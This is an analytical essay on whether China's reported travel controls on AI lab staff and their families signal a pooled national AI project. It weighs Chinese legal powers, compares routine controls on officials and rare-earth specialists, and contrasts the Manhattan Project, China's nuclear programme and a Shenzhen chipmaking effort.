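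According to *China further enhances state secrets protection*, by the international law firm Baker McKenzie, classified researchers need prior approval to travel abroad while in the post and face restrictions on both travel and re-employment after leaving it. If officials had classified DeepSeek's core staff, the re-employment restrictions could make it difficult for those staff to join other Chinese labs.

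### What employers can enforce

An employer can hold an employee's passport, but it cannot order border officers to stop anyone. Song and Guan draw this distinction when they discuss public officials, a category that includes managers of state-owned enterprises. For these officials, travelling without the employer's approval or failing to hand back a passport is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. Another authority can still ban someone from travelling even if their employer has approved the trip.

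High-Flyer, which reportedly held the passports of key DeepSeek staff, is a private hedge fund, and its engineers are not public officials merely because their work is important. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport illegally, so High-Flyer presumably relied on its employees' consent or an official request, though employees may find it hard to refuse a manager.

Companies also have a new reason to control travel themselves. Song and Guan recommend that technology companies vet trips by core technical staff in advance and record what the travellers may discuss. They mention AI researchers alongside staff in chips, medicine, aerospace and quantum technology. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), another law firm's briefing, predicts that Chinese companies may become more cautious about exporting technology. If journalists find in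 2027 that another lab requires permission for foreign trips, the lab may simply have followed its lawyers' advice.

State Council Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026, also controls the movement of staff, through rules on outbound investment, meaning money and assets that people or companies in China put into businesses abroad. According to Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology to another country and requires authorisation to transfer restricted technology. The article also covers transfers made through technical staff posted abroad, training, or guidance given across borders.

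This could affect everyday arrangements at an AI company. For example, a lab with a new Singapore office might need authorisation for what its Beijing engineers teach the staff there. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, advise companies to check whether overseas teams can reach model parameters or development systems in China. The order also provides for security reviews of investments and of later sales of the foreign assets. It came too late to apply to Manus, which had moved its team to Singapore a year earlier.

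Order 837 leaves the entry and exit of personnel to other laws and regulations, according to a summary by AASTOCKS, a Hong Kong financial news service. It applies to investment, so it does not cover an engineer's personal travel. But an engineer who helped a company break the order might commit the sort of violation that Article 4 of Order 841 requires. CMS concludes that the two orders together provide an express legal basis for restricting travel in cases that involve technology exports.

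### Where the approval lists could come from

Order 841 cannot have been the original basis for the reported lists. Bloomberg described the approval requirement on 26 May, about two months before the government published the order and nearly four months before it took effect. The order's criteria do not match either, because officials reportedly chose people for their importance, not for anything they had done. The extension to families fits even less well, since relatives have presumably not violated export controls. Officials may have started using the order since September, but they would still need another legal basis for listing people who had broken no rule.

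Classified status is a better match for the approval requirement. The phrase "relevant authorities" in Bloomberg Law's text resembles the wording of Article 45, though Chinese officials use that phrase in all sorts of rules. If this is the basis, the state regards some of the labs' knowledge as its own secret, perhaps because the labs do classified work for it. That would make a pooled national effort slightly more likely, although a company can do secret work for the army without sharing a team with its rivals. This explanation is weaker because Article 45 does not mention relatives. It would also be doubtful if people on the list resigned and soon started work at other labs, because the waiting period should make that difficult.

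Officials could instead be using Article 12(5) of the 2013 law. A department could impose an exit ban on each listed person and lift it whenever it approved a trip. The law does not describe such an arrangement, but neither Article 12 nor Article 65 seems to rule it out. A department might also extend the bans to families, perhaps by arguing that a foreign government could pressure an executive through a spouse abroad. If this explanation is right, central government departments make the decisions, even if provincial officials suggest the names. Officials should also have issued some written notices since 15 September, unless they used the national security exception every time.

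A third possibility is that officials give informal instructions to companies or individuals. An agency might tell Alibaba which employees need approval to travel, and Alibaba would then block any trip that lacked it. State-owned enterprises already hold the passports of some senior staff, so officials would only be extending a familiar practice to private firms. Informal instructions could cover families too. Some public officials already have to report when a spouse or child moves abroad, as Song and Guan note, and an executive hoping to keep the government's goodwill might agree to something similar.

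Informal instructions seem the most likely basis for the requirement, perhaps backed by the threat of an exit ban under the 2013 law. They would explain why the requirement existed before Order 841, how it could reach relatives, and why nobody has published a rule for AI staff, although a secret rule is also possible. This conclusion is tentative because it comes from comparing laws with anonymous accounts. Officials may also use different powers for different people. For example, they might classify an engineer on a military contract but only phone the founder of a start-up.

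If the lists are based on informal instructions, they are weaker evidence of central planning than they first appear. A ministry or a province could start such a scheme without a decision by the State Council, and several agencies could keep separate lists. A written notice would be the best evidence of which legal power is used, because it should name the authority and the legal ground. Without one, it would help to know who stops people from travelling. If border officers turned back an engineer who had a valid passport and the employer's permission, a formal exit ban would be the likely reason, whereas a manager who refused to return the engineer's passport might be acting without any formal decision.

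### None of these powers can assign people

All of these instruments restrict what people can do. The waiting period in the State Secrets Law comes closest to controlling where a researcher works, because it can keep them from taking a new job. Under Article 51, secrecy officials must also advise an employer to move a person out of a classified post after a serious breach of the rules. But neither provision lets officials choose the next employer. Officials could keep every senior DeepSeek engineer in China and still have no power to put them on a team with Moonshot engineers.

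The National Defence Mobilisation Law, passed in 2010, comes closer. Once the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has decided to mobilise, local governments can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service. In an emergency, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act before the Standing Committee decides, but they must report to it at the same time. Defence service means supporting military operations, preventing and relieving war damage, and helping to keep public order. Training a language model does not obviously fit this definition, though officials might argue that a military model supports operations. Officials could also use the law's provisions on military research and production to give tasks to whole organisations.

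This law could therefore support a pooled national effort in a war or serious crisis, but it is unlikely to be used for a quiet project in peacetime. A decision to mobilise would be a major political event, and other countries would probably see it as preparation for war.

In ordinary times, a researcher must at least formally consent to a transfer. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer and an employee must agree to change their contract, and a new employer needs its own contract with the employee. Members of the Communist Party also promise to accept the Party's assignments, but this duty does not bind researchers who have not joined.

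The state might easily obtain formal consent to move researchers. A ministry could ask Alibaba and DeepSeek to lend twenty engineers each, and their founders might find that request as hard to decline as the advice not to visit the United States. The engineers could keep their contracts and salaries while on secondment. Because everyone would have agreed on paper, the state would not need a legal power to assign researchers. The lack of a mobilisation order is therefore only weak evidence against a pooled national effort. Evidence of one would more likely appear in secondment agreements, research contracts and staff lists.

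## Comparing with routine controls on other sensitive staff

Chinese authorities limited foreign travel by many other groups before the reports about DeepSeek and Alibaba appeared. If people under those limits usually stayed in their old jobs, the limits on AI staff are weak evidence of a national training project.

| Group | Earliest reported step | Control | Link to a pooled project |
|---|---|---|---|
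| Senior officials | 1999 | Tighter rules on private trips, then advance reporting | None |
| Staff of state companies and banks | 2014 | Approval and passport custody | None reported |
| University leaders, later other staff | 2014 | Approval and passport custody | None reported |
| Schoolteachers | 2018 or earlier | Approval and passport custody | None |
| Nuclear scientists | Unclear | Restrictions on foreign travel | State weapons programme already existed |
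| Rare-earth specialists | 2025 | Staff lists and some passport custody | None reported, though the state had been merging producers since 2010 |

### Officials, state employees and teachers

The oldest of these rules was meant to stop senior officials from defecting or fleeing with embezzled money. In 1999 Beijing told local governments to tighten control over officials' private trips, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers*. Since 2003 senior officials and people who handle state secrets have had to report foreign travel in advance, and border officers receive their names, according to The New York Times' *No passports, no study abroad*. In 2014, during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, the limits spread to important state financial institutions and to the leaders of state companies and universities.

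Employers usually control travel by holding their employees' passports. An employee who wants a holiday abroad has to apply to "borrow" the passport and describe the whole trip. Most annual quotas allow fewer than ten days of foreign travel, and many people never apply. One official in a south-eastern province had already bought plane tickets to her son's graduation at Oxford when her employer refused permission because nobody had approved such a request before.

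Limits on state workers' travel have widened since 2021. Reuters' *China tightens overseas travel for bankers and state workers* (2023) cites ten current and former state employees who described bans, shorter trips and confidentiality training before departure. Reuters also found that eight government bodies, including the national pension fund, had each published a notice of stricter rules. This evidence is stronger than any available on AI staff, for whom nobody has produced a written notice. Reuters reported that the authorities were also mapping state workers' family ties to other countries, and an expert on Chinese politics attributed the travel curbs to fear of espionage.

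Nobody has published the total number of people affected. The South China Morning Post reports that 167 million people work for non-private employers in Chinese cities, but many of them face no travel limits. If even one in twenty did, more than eight million people would be affected. One of the few local figures comes from Mangya, a county in Qinghai province, which pledged in April 2024 that more than 1,000 officials, over 5 per cent of its population, would hold no foreign travel documents.

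Many of the people affected don't know any secrets. Radio Free Asia's *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'* reported that in 2018 teachers in Fujian, Shandong and Inner Mongolia learned that they needed approval to travel, and some had to hand in their passports. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that passport "safekeeping" had since spread to lower-level employees at schools, universities and hospitals. A nurse in Zhejiang told The New York Times that she would need four layers of approval to go abroad, though nurses at other hospitals in her city still had their passports.

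Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told the newspaper that many of these restrictions probably did not come from a clear central order. Liu thought mid-level officials were trying to avoid trouble at a time when anything foreign seemed risky. The same could be true of AI, since a provincial official who would be blamed if a famous engineer emigrated has a reason to restrict travel even if Beijing has no plan for that engineer.

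Formal exit bans are common too. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) counts 178 Chinese laws and regulations with provisions on stopping people from leaving. In the three years before March 2019, courts used such restrictions on 34,000 people who had not met court-ordered obligations. An exit ban on a company founder is therefore much less unusual than it sounds to people outside China.

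University researchers are a closer comparison with AI staff than nurses are. In many cities public employees may no longer make business trips abroad for "ordinary research, exchange and study". The Inner Mongolia University of Technology told staff not to meet outside parties abroad without authorisation. These rules restrict researchers' contact with foreign colleagues but do not move them from their universities.

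Nuclear scientists are less useful for a baseline because many of them already worked for a state weapons programme. Their case shows that travel limits can accompany a pooled project, but not how often the state imposes limits without one.

### Rare-earth specialists

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as the magnets in electric cars and missiles. They are hard to separate because their chemical properties are similar, and much of China's advantage is knowing how to separate them cheaply. China learned partly from visits abroad. Mark Smith, a former head of the American company Molycorp, told Michigan Public (2025) that Chinese visitors toured its California plant in the 1980s and 1990s and were allowed to take pictures, and that "they took it back to China."

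Beijing now wants to prevent the same thing from happening in reverse. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce ministry had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their experts. CISTEC, the Japanese export-control organisation, summarised the report in detail a week later. The lists had to include each person's specialism, education, research history and personal details. They covered people who process the metals and people who make magnets. The aim was to build an official register, monitor the experts, and stop leaks and unauthorised travel.

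The passport claim had less support at first. The Journal reported in its headline, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), that China was "taking away passports", but CISTEC's summary attributes this to one person, who said that some experts had to hand theirs to employers or local authorities. A year later Jackson, Scheyder and colleagues, writing for Reuters, cited three people who said that some technicians had to surrender their passports but did not identify the government body responsible. They said the crackdown had intensified after April 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs. Two newsrooms have now reported that rare-earth specialists had to hand over their passports, so this claim has better support than the one about DeepSeek's staff.

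Other measures followed. In June 2025 state media described a series of resignations among top managers at the state-owned producers and warned that foreign companies were trying to recruit industry veterans, according to Asia Times. Authorities in parts of the country then tried out new rules:

- People who left these jobs could not work for similar companies overseas for three years.
- Staff in key posts had to tell the Communist Party organisation in advance if their children planned to study abroad.
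- Relatives of core staff had to apply well ahead of any foreign trip.
- Documents sent from company networks carried digital watermarks that would raise an alert if the files turned up overseas.

The rule for relatives closely resembles the one Bloomberg reported in September 2026 for the families of AI and chip executives. Officials had tried such a rule in an industry with no known plan to bring researchers together before applying it to AI, where it looked unusual.

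The government also restricted technical knowledge. In October 2025 the commerce ministry's Announcement 62 required a licence to export technology for mining, separating and recycling rare earths and for making magnets from them. Its definition of an exporter includes individual Chinese citizens, so an engineer who advised a foreign refinery could need a licence. China soon suspended the announcement until 10 November 2026, after trade talks with the United States, according to the Japan External Trade Organization (2026), in *中国レアアース輸出管理の新たな動向*. Xu (2026) reports in *China’s new front in rare earth export violations* that the authorities began offering rewards for reporting export violations in June 2026.

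No pooled research project seems to have followed. Almost a year after the lists, Jackson and colleagues counted more than 40 specialist rare-earth laboratories in China and at least 11 universities and colleges that together enrolled over 500 students a year in the subject. Companies also went on dealing with the state separately. Around the time of the lists, the magnet makers JL Mag and Zhong Ke San Huan were obtaining their own export licences, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. Smith (2026) reported in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* that in September 2026 some suppliers were refusing to ship to the United States because they feared repercussions from Beijing. They were under political pressure but still deciding for themselves whom to sell to.

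The consolidation of the rare earth industry complicates this comparison. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) reports that since 2010 the state has consolidated an industry of hundreds of small private mines and refineries into two state-owned groups with strict production quotas. The state began this process about 15 years before the staff lists, as part of a crackdown on what it called "excessive exploitation" of the ore. The process covered mines and production quotas but left dozens of laboratories in place. This weakens the argument that the passport controls came later to protect the pooling.

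The episode does show that Beijing is willing to combine competing companies when it thinks competition is wasteful. It merged rare earth companies openly, over years. A secret AI project would look different, so the lack of a similar merger among AI labs is only mildly reassuring.

If a list of AI researchers similar to the rare-earth lists leaked, the specialisms and research histories on it would not alone be good evidence of a planned mobilisation. The commerce ministry reportedly collected those details for the rare-earth lists to guard secrets, perhaps because officials needed to know who had knowledge worth guarding. Notes on who could replace whom, or on when people would be available, would be harder to explain as secrecy measures.

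Rare earths are an imperfect stand-in for AI because separation experts are useful in many plants at once, whereas a government might want its best AI researchers to work on one very large training run. The state may therefore have had less reason to pool its rare-earth experts. The case is good evidence that China imposes this whole set of controls for secrecy alone, but we cannot use it to estimate how much more likely the controls would be if a national AI project existed.

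### Battery, solar and chip engineers

The evidence for battery and solar engineers is mostly commentary. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected Order 841, the border regulation of September 2026, to affect people who know about battery electrolytes, advanced solar cells and rare-earth separation. A columnist using the pen name Xinghe Duke wrote that foreign companies had offered Chinese engineers higher pay, equity and green cards to help build copies of Chinese factories in Vietnam, India or Mexico. Nobody quoted in the article described a battery engineer losing a passport.

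Some observers told Asia Times that gaps in the rare-earth controls may have prompted Beijing's order tightening its exit rules. If so, the order shouldn't be treated as a step in an AI plan just because it took effect a few months after the first reports of travel approval for lab staff.

The clearest report on chip engineers is Bloomberg's account of travel approval for executives' families. Chips are also an awkward comparison because the state has run chip programmes that brought together staff from different organisations.

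### Does it matter that the labs are private?

The main objection to these comparisons is that AI labs are private companies. Nusca accepted that China had held the passports of academics, public employees and state-company executives for years, but saw the focus on AI and the deeper reach into the private sector as new. On this view, the state would extend such controls further into the private sector only for something more important than ordinary secrecy.

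Such controls were already not limited to state employers. The rare-earth lists covered magnet makers outside the two state groups, and in spring 2024 a media group with mixed state and private ownership began taking its journalists' passports, according to the South China Morning Post. More importantly, extending controls to private AI companies does not imply a new purpose. Controls on nuclear scientists never had to reach private employers because Chinese nuclear secrets are in state institutes, but China's best language models come mostly from private companies. The government would have to extend its controls to those companies whether it only wanted to stop leaks or was preparing to pool their staff.

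In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen argues that China has begun to govern elite scientists and engineers like other strategic assets. He is probably right, but this is not evidence for a national project. China controls rare earths, another strategic asset, largely by licensing exports, while many organisations continue to use them at home.

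The argument from novelty still has some force because travel limits could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep researchers. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. A government that accepts this risk must think AI matters a great deal. That makes a national project slightly more likely, since nobody would pool researchers in a field they considered minor, but it also makes strict secrecy more likely.

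Rules about work inside China would signal a new purpose. For example, officials might require approval before a researcher moved from one Chinese lab to another, or stop people from resigning while they were needed on a state project. The three-year rule in rare earths restricted only work for overseas companies. The closest known step in AI is the reported instruction to headhunters in 2025 to leave DeepSeek's staff alone, which kept a team in place.

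The government also has some reasons to limit travel that are specific to AI. Foreign pay offers are the least distinctive, since officials also worry about them in rare earths and batteries. The possibility that a whole company might leave is more particular to AI. Manus moved its team to Singapore, which a rare-earth producer could not do with its mine. An AI company's main assets are its people, its code and its access to computing power, which it can rent abroad, so controlling the founders' travel is one of the few ways to keep such a company in China. This would also explain why officials limited travel by founders and executives as well as researchers, and later by their families.

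Fear that a foreign government might detain an executive is a weaker explanation. It fits the early advice to avoid the United States and its allies, but it poorly explains a rule that seems to cover every foreign destination, including countries unlikely to arrest a Chinese engineer at America's request.

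## What staff movements looked like in real mobilisations

Travel controls on teachers, bankers and rare-earth specialists left nearly all of them in their old jobs. By contrast, three secret programmes brought together scientists from different organisations: the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, China's nuclear and missile programme from 1955, and a current Chinese effort to build the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. Outsiders could still see parts of each long before any official announcement.

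### The Manhattan Project

Between 100,000 and 150,000 people worked on the American bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Hanel, 2016). Most of them built or ran factories. The scientists who designed the weapon worked at Los Alamos, a closed laboratory in New Mexico.

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had to persuade scientists to join and spent the first three months of 1943 crossing the country to recruit them. The US Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos* names nine universities whose people joined, including Princeton, Stanford and Columbia. The physicist Robert Bacher promised to resign if the Army took over the laboratory, and Isidor Rabi refused to move but became a consultant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the scientists in uniform but backed down when many objected, according to the Department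 of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

Colleagues noticed the departures quickly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam saw people disappear from the university and was then invited to work somewhere in New Mexico. According to White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Life at Los Alamos* (2020), he borrowed a guidebook to the state from the university library and found, in the list of borrowers, several people who had disappeared a week or two earlier. He could tell roughly where they had gone but not why. American physicists were also leaving their universities to work on radar, so a departure did not show that someone was working on a bomb.

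The Army could not hide the building work at Los Alamos either. According to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973), an official account of the laboratory's non-scientific side, isolation was perhaps the first requirement for the site, and even its name was secret. But the government had to file court petitions to take private land, pay ranchers to give up their grazing permits and have a proper road built up the mountain.

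In March 1944, a year after the first scientists arrived at Los Alamos, the Cleveland Press in Ohio published an article about the site by its columnist John Raper, who had heard about it on holiday. The article, which *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints in full, named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and estimated the population at 5,000 to 6,000. It was much less accurate about the site's purpose. Local people told Raper that the scientists were developing poison gas, explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Germany and Japan seem to have made little use of the article, and the purpose stayed out of the newspapers until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

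Smaller leaks were common. Security agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have involved careless talk.

The most famous clue was the disappearance of articles on nuclear topics from scientific journals. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed it in 1942 when he looked through recent foreign issues. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. The army released him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

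Flyorov was right, but the silence in the journals began before there was a large project to hide. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, traces it to the physicists themselves. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. The attempt failed when a French team insisted on publishing. In June 1940, as France was falling to the German army, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to read papers on nuclear fission before American journals printed them. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. The government took no part, and its uranium committee was doing almost nothing.

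By late 1940, physicists in America had stopped publishing on fission because they thought the subject was dangerous, but most of them were still at their own universities. Someone who inferred a huge American bomb project from the missing papers would have been about two years too early. If Chinese labs stopped describing their training methods, the same caution could explain it, or commercial rivalry could, since the leading American AI companies also say little about how they train their best models.

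The people organising a secret project today would also know this story. 刘皓然 described in the Chinese newspaper Global Times how the missing articles gave the American project away. An organiser who had learned from this could let some researchers keep publishing. The wartime censors allowed harmless papers through, and many of the papers they held back appeared later. For example, the journal Physical Review printed the discovery of plutonium in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

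Los Alamos was far more restrictive than anything journalists have reported about Chinese AI labs. Until autumn 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. From December 1943, censors read their private letters, most of which carried the same address, a post office box in Santa Fe. Prominent scientists travelled under code names, and Oppenheimer's was James Oberhelm. Travel between the project's sites required Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Families moved too, though the scientists could not tell their wives where they were going or why, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory.

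### China's nuclear and missile programme

China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. According to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010), the scientific staff of the country's only nuclear physics institute, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, grew from 90 at the end of 1954 to 550 three years later. By 1958 the government had created a separate Nuclear Weapons Institute, and more than a thousand scientists and technicians moved there from the older institute over the next several years.

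The government also recruited people who had not yet started a career. In 1958 it chose the physicist Deng Jiaxian to lead the weapons work, and he began with a team of recent graduates whose average age was 23, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s ‘father of 2 bombs’ only emerged from the shadows*. New university departments trained more recruits. An outsider who followed only famous scientists would have missed most of these people.

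At first the Soviet Union gave China a research reactor and advisers, and promised it a sample atomic bomb. In 1959 it put off delivering the bomb, and a year later it withdrew its advisers. China then moved several of its most senior physicists, including Wang Ganchang, into its nuclear weapons project full-time.

The physicist Wang Ganchang had been easy for foreign colleagues to follow. From 1956 he worked at an international research centre in Dubna, near Moscow, where he became deputy director and led the group that discovered a new antiparticle in 1959. After joining the weapons project, he used the name Wang Jing for about 17 years. Physicists abroad could have noticed within a year or two that he had stopped publishing, but they would have struggled to tell why, because Chinese scientists were also disappearing for political reasons. In the purge that began in 1957, the Communist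 Party branded 167 scientists at the Academy as "rightists", and the government sent many people with that label to labour camps.

After China decided to build a bomb, it sent Wang Ganchang, one of its best nuclear physicists, to Dubna in the Soviet Union for several years. He therefore travelled abroad more at the start of a real mobilisation. If Chinese AI researchers kept visiting foreign conferences, that would not rule out a national project in its early stages. The comparison with a trip to California is loose, because the Soviet Union was an ally and had knowledge that China needed.

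One official, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, could assign people across institutions. He was a vice-premier, led the Party's science group and ran the nuclear weapons project. From 1958 he also chaired a powerful defence science commission, which oversaw the programme for Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai. Some institutes answered to both the Academy and the Second Ministry of Machine Building, whose name did not reveal its work. The historian Wang found that few scientists refused when the government called on them, whether out of patriotism or because their careers depended on it.

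By 1966 the Academy's office for weapons and space work controlled 47 institutes and 11,328 scientists and engineers, 46 per cent of the Academy's total. Other institutes also did defence research. If a national AI project took a similar share of the leading labs' staff, the labs could hardly keep operating as before.

The missile programme depended even more on one person, Qian Xuesen, an aerodynamics expert whom the United States had detained as a suspected communist. The government launched the programme largely because he had returned to China.

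Work on the bomb moved to a remote base in Qinghai province, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) identifies as Base 221. Wei Shijie, who tested explosives, joined in 1964 straight after graduating in physics. People at the base were isolated for years, and the South China Morning Post reports that scientists there were cut off from their families. Deng was not allowed to visit his seriously ill mother until after the first bomb test, in October 1964. *Factory 221* (The World of Chinese, 2015) reports that soldiers who had served at the base told people at home they had been growing potatoes. Many workers could have revealed little because they did not know what they were making, as the title of China Daily's *Nuclear testing so secret workers didn't know* (2014) suggests.

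The Chinese public learned of the bomb a few hours after the first test, nearly ten years after the decision to build it. Foreign governments knew earlier because American satellites had photographed construction at the desert test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly about two weeks beforehand that a test might be near. The scientists' names took much longer to come out. Yu Min, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, stayed anonymous until officials declassified the files in 1998, according to Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019).

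### The chipmaking machine

The third case is much closer to AI in time, place and technology. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that a team in a closed laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype chipmaking machine. Former ASML engineers had finished it early that year by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had made no working chips, and it still had made none by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

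The project used money to attract Chinese-born engineers from abroad and drew on companies and state institutes at home. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Recently retired ASML staff were the best targets because they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties. Around 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled machine parts while a camera above each desk filmed their work.

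The government runs the project, but three of Reuters' sources said Huawei coordinates a network of firms and research institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei has sent its own employees to offices, factories and research centres around the country. Those on the chip teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week, and the more sensitive teams have limited access to their phones. Few people at Huawei know how large the effort is.

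One engineer from ASML received a generous bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, the engineer recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases. A second source independently confirmed the false cards, so this detail is better supported than most reports about travel by AI staff. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities answered Reuters' questions.

Outsiders could have seen much of this years earlier. The bonuses were in government policy documents, and Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Lin Nan, who used to head ASML's work on light sources, joined an institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun that had worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. An outsider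 could tell from this that China was spending heavily on the technology and hiring from ASML. The Shenzhen laboratory, the prototype and the names of the people inside stayed hidden until Reuters found sources who knew about them.

The case passes only some of the four tests for a pooled national effort. People from many organisations contribute, the government directs them, and they seem to be working towards one machine. It is less clear that they work as one team, since Huawei keeps its groups apart, or that rival projects have stopped. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a Chinese start-up demonstrated its own EUV light source in public in October 2026. The start-up may belong to the same network, but a state that had merged all work on the technology would have little reason to allow the demonstration. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's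 DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, describes a similar arrangement for an older type of machine, in which Huawei supports suppliers and introduces them to big chipmakers, but the suppliers remain separate companies.

This looser model may be more likely for AI. A company such as Huawei or Alibaba could coordinate a state project while other labs each worked on part of it and kept their own names, offices and products.

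Reuters' sources made the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and it has already caused confusion. Semafor's headline, *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), includes "AI" because AI needs advanced chips. Nobody in the Shenzhen laboratory was reported to be training a model, so the story is evidence that China can run a secret technology project with staff from many places, but not that it is running one for AI models.

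### Which traces recur

| Trace | Manhattan Project | Chinese nuclear and missile programme | Chipmaking machine | Routine control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Scientists and families moved to closed sites | Staff moved to remote bases | Recruits entered a closed compound; Huawei sent staff around the country | Not reported |
| Publication silence | Began in 1940, before the large project | Work and some names stayed secret for decades | Partial, since institutes kept filing patents | Common |
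| Assignment across institutions | Staff came from at least nine universities | More than 1,000 people left one institute for the weapons institute | Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes | Not reported |
| Changed names | Code names for prominent scientists on journeys | Wang Ganchang used an alias for about 17 years | Identity cards in false names | Not reported |
| Family arrangements | Families came too, without knowing why | Long separations and cover stories | Some staff may not go home during the week | Some relatives need approval for foreign trips |
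| Travel limits | Residents could rarely leave the area | Staff were isolated; Deng could not visit a sick parent | Some staff must stay on site during the week | Common, for trips abroad |

All three programmes involved relocation, assignment across institutions and changed names, none of which appear in the reports about teachers, bankers or rare-earth specialists. A lack of publications is a much less useful sign of mobilisation because secrecy alone can cause it.

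The organisers of all three programmes restricted movement inside the country. A physicist at Los Alamos could not freely visit Albuquerque, and a Huawei engineer on a chip team may not be able to sleep at home on weeknights. The reported limits on Chinese AI staff apply only to foreign trips, as did the exit ban on the Manus founders. A report that DeepSeek engineers needed permission to leave Hangzhou would therefore be much stronger evidence of a national training effort than another report about their passports.

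The same is true of family arrangements. Making relatives ask permission for a holiday abroad is quite different from keeping an engineer's workplace secret from their spouse.

Changed names would be very strong evidence of a national effort, since almost no employer issues false identity cards to protect trade secrets, but outsiders rarely learn of them in time. Foreign readers heard about the aliases in Shenzhen only when two people talked to Reuters, at least several months after the engineers received them. Outsiders are more likely to notice that people from several organisations have started to work together or have all gone quiet at once.

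Three cases are too few to show how often a pooled project leaves each trace. A project that failed early or hid its staff perfectly would also not be in the table, so the table probably makes secret projects look easier to spot than they are.

### Would an AI project leave the same traces?

An AI project would need far fewer people. Nearly 300 names appear on DeepSeek's V4 model. Los Alamos alone had more than 6,000 residents by the end of the war, according to PBS, though that figure includes families and support staff. A team of 300 engineers would fit on a couple of floors of an office block, so the project would not need a new town. The data centres would be larger and easier to see, but China is building many of those anyway.

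Fewer people also means fewer leaks. The Manhattan Project had 1,500 leak cases among 100,000 to 150,000 workers, or 10 to 15 per thousand. At that rate, a team of 300 would produce three to five leaks over a similar period, and most of the wartime leaks never reached a newspaper. This is a very rough guide, because modern engineers have phones and friends at rival companies, and a factory worker in 1944 had less to give away than a scientist. But a small project could plausibly stay secret for a year or two.

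The Cleveland Press described Los Alamos a year after it opened, Flyorov noticed that articles were missing about two years after they stopped appearing, and Reuters reported on the Shenzhen laboratory six years after the recruitment drive began. A large training run usually takes weeks or months, and although preparing for it takes longer, the organisers could have a finished model before comparable traces came to light.

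Relocation is the sign of a mobilisation that an AI project could most easily avoid. The physicists needed a test range and the Shenzhen engineers need a machine that fills most of a factory floor, but AI researchers start and monitor training runs over a network. An engineer in Hangzhou could train a model on chips in Inner Mongolia without moving there. The main reason to bring people together anyway is security. Remote access gives foreign spies a way in, and officials who worry about what an engineer might say on holiday may not want that engineer working on a secret model from home. If they insisted on a closed site, it could be across town from the old office, in which case the engineer's former colleagues would notice the absence but the neighbours would see nothing odd.

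Private ownership makes some signs of a mobilisation easier to detect. University physicists had no customers in 1943, so their departure left no missing product for outsiders to notice. The leading Chinese labs sell services and release models that thousands of developers test within hours. Z.ai and MiniMax also have shareholders in Hong Kong, who would want to know why senior researchers had left. A lab that lost its core team would struggle to hide the effects for long unless it had prepared replacements.

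The state could still use private companies. Huawei is one, and it coordinates the chipmaking project while selling phones. People also joined the three programmes in very different ways. Oppenheimer persuaded them, Nie's organisation assigned them, and the chip project's recruiters offered them large sums. Staff at an AI start-up may own shares worth far more than a signing bonus, so the state might have to compensate them or let them keep their shares, perhaps through secondment.

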